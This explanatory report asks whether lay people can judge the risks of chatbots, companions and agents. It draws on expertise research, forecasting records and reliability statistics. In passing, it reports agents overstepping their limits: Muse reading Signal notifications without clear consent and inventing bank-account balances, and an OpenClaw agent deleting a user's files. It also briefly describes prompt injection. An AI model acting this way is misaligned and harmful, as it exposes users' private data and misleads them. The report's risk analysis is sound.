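# How non-technical people can assess the risks of AI bots when experts have little experience of them

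## The question and the argument that nobody can answer it

AI bots are computer programs that talk with people or act for them, using a model trained on very large amounts of text and other data. Most people who use them have no training in building, testing or securing AI systems, but they still have to decide what a bot may see and do. In September 2026, Meta (the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp) released a personal agent called Muse in the United States. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), anyone can use it without technical experience. Users must choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send email in their name, and whether it may pay for things.

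Suppose this person looks for advice before granting an agent any access. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* describes two experts who differ. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity specialist, would love the help but trusts none of the agents on the market with his email or bank details. Matt Fredrikson, founder of the security company Gray Swan AI, gives his own agents a fair amount of freedom, but he watches them with tools his company makes, so his example offers little reassurance to someone without those tools. The public is divided too. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 American adults, in which 68% used an agent at least weekly for a personal task and 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, even for a purchase they had asked for. The survey came from SEON, which sells fraud prevention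 and stands to gain from such worry. Discomfort ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers, but nobody can tell from these figures which generation judges the risk about correctly.

Can a person in this position assess the risk at all? There is a short argument that neither they nor anyone they might ask can do so. But "bot" and "risk" can each mean several things, and the argument is hard to judge without separating those meanings.

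### Chatbots, companions and agents

A chatbot replies to what a person types or says. A companion is a chatbot that people use as a kind of friend or partner. An agent takes actions, such as sending email, buying things or running programs. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explained that a chatbot helps someone word a reply to a colleague's email, whereas an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what its user might want to say, and send the answer itself. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a sensation in January 2026, can manage a calendar, shop and write messages once its user connects it to the relevant programs, as Ma described in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (2026).

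The kinds can overlap within a single product. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented thirty prominent agents. They pointed out that ChatGPT uses the same window for everything from answering a question to acting on websites, so a user may not notice when a request starts to have consequences outside the conversation. They also found that nearly all thirty relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If one of these bots is more dangerous than another, the reason is often something other than the model.

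Suppose a model misreads a landlord's letter and drafts a reply that accepts a higher rent. A chatbot shows the draft on a screen, and the tenant sees the mistake. An agent that is allowed to send email sends the same draft to the landlord. The error is the same, and the model may be too, but the two cases differ in what the surrounding software lets the output do and whether a person looks at it first. More generally, Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, while agents can cause it directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts helped to shape, adds that people find it harder to step in before an agent's failure does damage.

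Access matters for deliberate attacks too. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a bot will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and the bot treats that text as an instruction. If the bot is a chatbot that isn't connected to anything, the likely result is a strange answer. The AI researcher Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such attacks serious: access to private data, contact with content from strangers, and a way to send information out. Ma reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw all three in OpenClaw, and any agent that reads and answers email has them too. If the same agent, running on the same model, loses its permission to send, it no longer has the most obvious way to leak the data.

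Companies build in checks for this reason. Meta states that Muse asks its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that a separate program called Sentinel controls what Muse can do on the internet. But approval requests rely on the user to check each action. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

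A companion bot can do harm without having access to anything, because any harm comes through the relationship. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of these users show more loneliness and less social contact. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, said in the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* that the use of companions had "spread like wildfire" over the past year. The risks of AI bots include both a companion being bad for a lonely person and an agent leaking a bank statement, and there is no reason to expect the same people to be good at assessing both.

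### Risk and uncertainty

Risk is how likely a harm is, together with how bad it would be. Both parts count. Compare an agent that has a 1 in 100 chance of wasting $50 with one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5,000. Multiplying likelihood by size gives the expected loss, and it comes out the same for both:

1/100 × $50 = 1/10,000 × $5,000 = $0.50

A household that could easily afford the $50 loss might be unable to afford the $5,000 one, and the figure of 50 cents doesn't show that difference. Calculating the figure also requires knowing how likely each loss is.

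In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which the chances can be measured and "uncertainty" for the rest. Some chances can be measured by calculation. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so the probability of a six is known to be 1/6 before anyone throws it, and a thousand throws will produce about 167 sixes. Other chances can be measured from statistics of past experience. A motor insurer cannot say which of its customers will crash next year, but with records of enough similar drivers it can say roughly how many will. Neither the dice player nor the insurer knows how the next case will turn out, but both can predict the approximate total for a large group because chance differences between cases largely average out.

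Knight calls a situation uncertain when nobody can put together such a group, generally because the situation is too close to unique. A newly released agent seems to fit this description. It could be grouped with its earlier versions, but those had different abilities, and the company may have changed the current one since last week. It could be grouped with other companies' agents, but those have different safeguards. Human assistants also lose documents and overspend, but for different reasons. Each group would give a different probability, and an agent has nothing like the symmetry of a die to show which one to use.

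Knight did not think the line was perfectly sharp. He wrote that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped by nearly any similarity, and that a person with a single decision to make will turn an opinion into something like odds and treat it like any other probability. He also observed that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are. So when someone says they are 95% sure that an agent is safe, the figure may reflect little more than how confident they feel.

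Most people use "risk" more loosely than Knight did, for any prospect of harm, measurable or not. The looser sense is convenient because we still need a word for harms whose odds are unknown. "Uncertainty" can keep Knight's meaning, that nobody knows the likelihood well enough to state it as one number.

### The sceptical argument

To assess a risk is to reach a judgement about it that one has good reason to rely on, so a lucky guess does not count. The argument then runs:

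1. To assess a bot's risk, a person needs the relevant knowledge or a reliable way to find someone who has it.
2. Non-technical people lack the knowledge.
3. Knowledge of risk comes from experience of similar cases, and nobody has that experience with these bots, so there is no expert to find.

Therefore non-technical people cannot assess the risk.

The reasoning is valid: whoever accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. The premises also have a good deal going for them.

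Premise 1 describes how people handle most technical matters. A patient cannot work out whether a drug will damage the liver, but does not need to if they can find a doctor or pharmacist who knows. The sceptic accepts this, but insists that such an expert must exist and that the patient needs a reliable way to recognise them.

The early weeks of Muse supply some evidence for premise 2. Reuters journalists, whose findings appeared in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta's own staff described things Muse had done unasked. One employee was surprised when it reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly given it access to. A colleague worked out that Muse had probably read her notifications, which it had permission to do by default on Android phones. When the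 journalists repeated the test with outside specialists, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from notifications. If someone who works at Meta did not know what she had agreed to, an ordinary customer was unlikely to know. Reading the public information about such agents would not have helped much either. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety-related matters for each of their thirty agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries.

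The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which turns Knight's point about groups into a point about people. Insurers know about drivers because there have been a great many drivers, but agents of this kind are new. Twenty-four of the thirty agents in the Index were released, or gained major new abilities to act, in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times reported more than ten million downloads of Muse, all since its launch in September 2026, so the public has had a few months' experience of it at most.

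Specialists also acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. Researchers at the 2026 International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that ways of governing agents are only just beginning to emerge, and that some of their own principles for managing agents rest on much less mature evidence than others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its risks in the world. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called large networks of agents uncharted territory. People in the industry have accidents with agents too. Axios recalled that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted an account of an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

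The sceptic's strongest evidence may be a message that Muse sent to another Meta employee along with a routine update about fishing weather. It gave balances for two bank accounts. The employee had never told Muse anything about his banking, and he feared the data was a stranger's. Meta's spokesperson said that the model had invented many such messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether this one was a leak or an invention. The two are different harms and call for different precautions, so an outsider who cannot tell them apart does not know which likelihood to estimate.

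If nobody has the necessary experience, the argument applies to the engineers who built the agent as well as to lay people, and premise 2 is redundant because premise 3 already covers everyone. Premise 2 is needed only if premise 3 is too strong and somebody does know something about some of these risks. The sceptic would then have to make the weaker claim that lay people have no reliable way to tell who knows. Premise 3 also combines a thesis about where knowledge of risk comes from, an assumption about how similar past cases have to be, and a factual claim about what anyone has seen so far. A person could accept one of these and doubt the others.

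### Who has to decide anyway

People have to decide whether to use a bot while the question of its risks is still unresolved, and turning it down is also a decision. Users bear the consequences most directly. The Straits Times reported that Meta's terms of service hold them responsible for what Muse does. The lawyer Douglas J. Wood told CBS News that if an agent overspends, the card issuer will argue that the customer authorised it, and that the customer would have no right to loss protection under federal law. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports that NatWest and Bank of America are among the lenders who have warned that shopping by agent is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. A customer may not know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong.

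The companies' advice does not remove the difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends caution about what access an agent gets, because an agent can make mistakes or be tricked even with the recommended safeguards in place. That is sensible, but to decide how cautious to be, people need some idea of how likely the mistakes are, and the sceptic says they cannot have one.

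Parents have to decide whether a child may confide in an AI companion, and employers whether an agent may handle customers' records. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Voters face the problem indirectly, through governments that can either act early, which may lock in rules that do not work, or wait for better evidence, which leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If the sceptical argument is sound, voters have no good grounds for preferring either course, and parents have none for saying yes or no.

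This report tests premise 3 in the sections on expertise, records of past use and earlier technologies, and premise 2 in the sections on lay judgement and first-hand use. It then tests premise 1 in the sections on deciding without known odds, on experts who disagree, and on testers, ratings and insurers.

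## What makes someone an expert, and which AI questions have experts

An expert is someone whose judgements on a stated kind of question are reliably better than a lay person's. Experience doesn't guarantee this, since some people pick shares for decades without beating the market. Nor is experience of the particular case always needed. An engineer can say that a bridge will not bear a certain lorry before any lorry has crossed it. The sceptic's third premise ties knowledge of risk to experience of similar cases, and the sceptic infers from it that AI bots are too new to have experts, but newness alone doesn't show this. Whether there are experts depends on what lets anyone become expert on a question and which questions about bots allow it, so it makes little sense to ask whether there are "AI experts" in general.

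### Practice with feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of professional judgement. Klein studied fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often excellent. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting how intuition goes wrong, including in professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had long practice in it, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn those cues.

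Nurses in neonatal intensive care can satisfy both conditions, because an infection changes a baby's appearance and behaviour in recurring ways, and blood tests soon show whether the nurse's suspicion was right. Someone who predicts a country's politics twenty years ahead satisfies neither, because each situation differs from the last and the outcome comes too late for the forecaster to learn much from it.

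A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker players don't know the next card, but better players tend to win over many hands, and Kahneman and Klein counted poker as regular enough for skill to develop. So a bot may answer the same request differently on two occasions, but that doesn't rule out expertise about it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the psychologist Robin Hogarth's story of an early-twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease to the patients he had picked out. A company that sells an agent could make a milder version of this mistake if it grows more confident because few customers complain, when they haven't noticed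 that their data has leaked.

Professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another without feeling any difference. In Kahneman and Klein's example, auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The two researchers concluded, much as Knight had, that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reach conclusions by reasoning. A security engineer does not have to watch a thousand agents to know that one without permission to send email can't send any, unless the permission system itself is faulty. This knowledge also comes from experience, but it is experience of the parts, such as computers and permission systems, and many of those are decades old even when the product is new. "Similar cases" in premise 3 therefore needn't mean earlier copies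 of the same bot. However, reasoning from the parts tends to show what can happen and seldom how often it will.

### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) how much of a field someone has to master before their opinion on it is worth having. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. As a test of interactional expertise, Collins, who had spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, answered written questions about their field. Most of the physicists who compared his answers with those of a gravitational-wave physicist could not tell which were which, although Collins could not have built or run a detector.

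Collins and Evans thought that interactional expertise required long conversation with people who do the work, and that reading alone, even reading research papers, would not produce it. Someone who has read a great deal about AI agents may have neither interactional expertise nor the expertise of people who do the work.

Contributory expertise doesn't require a degree. Collins and Evans drew on Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, whose land received fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. The farmers were not experts on radiation, but they were experts on the local land and knew how sheep graze on the fells and what happens to them when they are penned in. Some of the official advice failed because the government scientists, who knew about radioactive caesium, did not use the farmers' knowledge.

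### What assessing a bot requires

Someone who wants to assess a bot thoroughly is in the same position as both the scientists and the farmers, because the knowledge they need is spread across several occupations.

People who build models know what kinds of output training tends to produce. For instance, a language model can write a plausible bank balance that doesn't come from any real account, which is how Meta explained the message its employee received from Muse. Builders also get quick feedback, since they can run a model thousands of times and look at the results. But these are test results, so the "evaluation gap" limits what builders can learn from them about a bot in use.

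Security specialists perhaps have the best conditions for learning, because whoever tries an attack usually finds out at once whether it worked. The specialists who helped Reuters test Muse on Signal messages, for example, had their answer as soon as they tried it. The environment is also regular, because a weakness in one agent often recurs in others that read strangers' text in the same way. Attackers make it less regular by changing their methods in response to new defences, so someone who knows every published attack may still be unable to predict what next year's attacks will look like or how many criminals will use them.

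Questions about AI companions call for expertise in medicine or psychology. A clinician may have treated hundreds of lonely or dependent people, which helps in recognising trouble. But clinicians get only slow and partial feedback on companions. They see the users who seek help and not the ones who are content, and they can't see how a patient would have felt without the bot. It takes statistics to separate the bot's effect from the loneliness that led someone to download it. Statistics is also needed to turn a handful of alarming reports into a rate, which requires knowing how many people used the bot without trouble.

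Finally, somebody has to know the setting where the bot will work. A bookkeeper at a small firm knows which suppliers legitimately change their bank details, which mistakes the accountant would catch in March, and which payments nobody would check again. No one at the company that made the bot knows these things. On these questions, the non-technical person is often the contributory expert, as the farmers were.

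Hardly anyone knows all of this first-hand. A model builder is a lay person on teenage loneliness, as is a psychologist on what an agent's permissions allow. Interactional expertise lets them work together, since the psychologist has to understand the engineer well enough to ask whether the bot remembers last week's conversation. It also makes it easier to misjudge who is an expert, because someone who only talks fluently about a field can sound like a practitioner to outsiders.

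### How forecasts of AI turned out

Knowing how a thing works is a different ability from predicting what it will do next. Forecasts can test the second ability because people can eventually compare them with events. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions across many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

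The most striking miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise doesn't prove a probability wrong. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models. Across all four questions, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. All four mistakes were underestimates, though they weren't independent, because the same general progress lay behind them.

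The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants. Green technology may help to explain why the specialists did not keep their lead. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The specialists' higher expectations of technology, which had helped them on AI, made them less accurate on hydrogen.

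Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the 3rd percentile. So on short-run questions the participants were experts in the sense that matters here, because they were reliably better than lay people.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For slow-moving quantities, lay people can therefore extend a line on a graph without finding an expert first.

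A good score is much less informative for unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of this outcome was 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, by the first forecaster's estimates and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, by the second's. The outcome therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, although their estimates differ tenfold.

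The tournament's organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views about the distant future to believe, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate participants included people who were very worried about this century and people who were not. A track record is therefore of limited use in choosing between experts, at least on questions so far ahead.

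Forecasters looked better in a later survey. The website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed answers from 421 of them. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. The questions covered scores on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

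| What they predicted | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
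| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were roughly right, and the one for security tasks was 20 points too low. These results are more consistent with those from 2022 than they may seem, because these forecasters followed AI closely and were looking one year ahead instead of three. Progress was also already fast when they answered, so extending the trend meant predicting more fast progress.

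They did worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. Besides getting revenue wrong by almost half, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. This kind of question is more relevant to someone deciding about a bot, because a benchmark score measures how capable a system is, and several other things have to happen before that capability hurts anyone.

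### A panel that keeps a record

The largest continuing effort to collect such forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed specialists, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) chose its 339 experts by looking for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. These are signs of standing, and nobody had tested whether such people predict well. The panel will test this, because its questions have precise rules for deciding the answer and participants earn more for accurate forecasts.

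Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, but individual experts did disagree. Where the survey let people express a range, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who consulted one of these experts at random might get quite a different answer from another.

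AI has already progressed faster than some near-term forecasts predicted. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented beneath the article that the set had only 15 problems, so five correct answers were enough to reach the 2030 forecast, which is a fair reason not to make too much of the result.

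Something similar happened during the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8), in April and May 2026. It asked about the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public had expected slower progress, with a median date of 2037 for reaching eight hours, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Experts seem to know more than lay people about where AI is heading in the next year or two, but they also seem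 to tend to underestimate its progress.

Wave 8 also included questions about much longer periods. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly defined as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert's central date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Nothing comparable has happened before, and the outcome will be known too late for most of these forecasters to learn from it.

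Experts and superforecasters usually agree, but they differed on a question relevant to AI companions. 68% of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Neither group has a track record of predictions on this kind of question.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Mathematics has the clearest case so far of a long-range AI forecast that can be compared with an early result. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's August and September 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts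 gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

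People who work in the field were surprised too. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao clearly has contributory expertise in mathematics, but predicting how soon a machine will do mathematics is a different task, and nobody had any practice at it.

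Forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 look low given these events. But a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from November 2026 can't count before November 2028. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, whom Reynolds interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For 2027 he will probably score better than colleagues who gave 10%, because of the Institute's rules rather than any insight into AI. The outcomes for the later dates are still open. According to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for Alpöge's proof, and its president has said that the rules date from before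 AI.

An early success doesn't refute the median expert's 60% forecast for 2040, because "by 2040" includes 2026. If the Institute accepts one of the proofs, an event the median expert considered more likely than not will have happened, and a single case can hardly show whether 60% or 80% was the better figure. The proofs do count against the forecast's timing. The median expert gave only a 20% chance of success by the end of 2030, which left two-thirds of the 60% for the following decade. Experts who had good reason to think a breakthrough was likely still had little idea when it would come.

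### What 272 specialists concluded about AI risks

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people directly about harm, using the Delphi method over three rounds between September and November 2025. In this method, participants give their judgements anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They decided for themselves which of 24 types of risk they knew about, and rated the likelihood and severity of only those.

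The participants put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 types if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the participants put the chance above 10% for five types and below 5% for none. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and said the main responsibility for dealing with the risks lay with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

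Saeri and colleagues describe the "10%" and their other figures as a summary of what participants believe, which may not match how often such things happen. They describe the participants as specialists in AI risk without a track record of accurate forecasting. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. In a Delphi study, participants read one another's reasons and may catch a misunderstanding or learn a fact, but they don't find out whether their forecasts were right. The participants disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Cybercrime has precedents, but Saeri and colleagues note that such estimates are especially hard to check for risks without a historical rate.

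The study is more reliable as an account of what can go wrong and who could prevent it. Someone who has spent two years in a government AI agency may well have learned which actors can fix a fault, even if they have learned nothing about the probability of a million deaths. The study also gives a reason not to treat expert concern as a single quantity. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to a person's unhealthy dependence on a companion, came 20th of 24 when people with relevant knowledge rated severity, but 8th when all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most. Part of the gap may come from people worrying about risks outside their own subject, and part from harms that the severity scale didn't capture well.

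### Which questions have experts

Someone about to connect an agent to their email may want to know whether a stranger's message could make it forward private emails. Security specialists can answer that, can often demonstrate the attack, and can say which permission to remove to block it. Model builders can say whether the agent is liable to invent a message that was never sent. Premise 3 is false of these questions because they are about mechanisms and known attacks, so it doesn't matter much that the product is only months old.

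Specialists and superforecasters also have a more modest expertise in near-term trends. They can predict better than most people how much longer the tasks that agents can handle will be next year, though they have often guessed too low and a simple trend line may do as well. Their forecasts can help someone judge whether today's clumsy agent will soon be competent enough to work unsupervised, but not whether it will be safe to let it do so.

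If the same person asks how likely this agent is to leak their letters in the coming year, a specialist who knows exactly how the leak would happen may have no better estimate than anyone else. The specialist would also need to know how many attackers there are and what share of attacks succeed. Someone could learn this by counting cases, but only if the harm is common enough and people notice and report it. Very rare harms may never provide enough cases. For effects that take decades, such as what growing up with a companion does to a child, the evidence will come too late for parents who have to decide now. Premise 3 may well be right about these questions, and a specialist's title or confidence is no reason to think otherwise.

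## What a record of past use can show

To estimate how often a bot does harm, people can start by counting its uses and its failures. The estimate depends more on the number of uses than on the months of use, though the sceptic measured the public's experience of Muse in months. Ten million downloads can lead to a great many uses in a few weeks. Even one person who has let an agent answer their email all autumn has a small record to judge it by.

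### What a clean record rules out

Imagine an agent that has the same probability, p, of making a serious mistake every time someone uses it, whatever happened the time before. It gets through one use without a mistake with probability 1 − p, and through n uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, a run of 300 clean uses would be close to impossible. If p were 0.1%, about three-quarters of such runs would be clean. A clean run is therefore evidence against high values of p, and by convention statisticians reject any value that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The borderline value solves the equation

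(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that it gives the maximum risk of a complication that none of their patients has had so far, provided there are more than 30 patients. For someone who uses a bot ten times a day, it works out like this:

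| Clean uses in a row | Failure rates ruled out, with 95% confidence | Time needed at ten uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above about 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | above about 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | above about 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | above about 1 in 1,000,000 | 820 years |

A month without trouble is thus decent evidence that an agent doesn't mishandle one email in twenty, but almost no evidence about mistakes that happen once in 100,000 emails, which may include serious ones such as emptying a bank account.

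The upper limit is a worst case and often a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast dye for medical scans. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye has had one. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye, though nobody has any reason to think the new dye is more dangerous. Winkler and colleagues instead started from the old dye's risk, allowed a 5% chance that the new dye was more than five times as dangerous, and then took the 167 patients into account. They estimated a 0.022% chance that the next patient would have a serious reaction, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

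Choosing a starting probability is much harder for a new agent because of Knight's problem, which is that each group the agent might belong to suggests a different probability. Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't help either, because statisticians have several standard ways of representing ignorance, and these can give very different results. When Winkler and colleagues applied a range of them to ten trials without a failure, the upper limits on the failure rate ran from almost zero to 23.8%.

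A high estimate of an error rate is not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-alarm rate was as high as the rule of three allows, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the researchers' best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. Similarly, someone who assumes the worst about how often a bot's fraud warnings are false may ignore one that should have prompted a call to the bank.

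### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that people want them to be far rarer than one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software like that used to control aircraft, where the target can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years.

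Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined data from one program whose probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years to find, because the remaining faults show up more and more rarely.

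Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two of them will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Suppose two of the versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that their system was hundreds of times safer than it is. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently.

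There is a reason for caution about using one bot to check another, which is that both may make the same mistakes. Nearly all of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on the same three families of models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying agents, cites a general result about systems that fail only when all their parts fail. Testing each part separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole, unless testers can assume something about how often the parts fail together.

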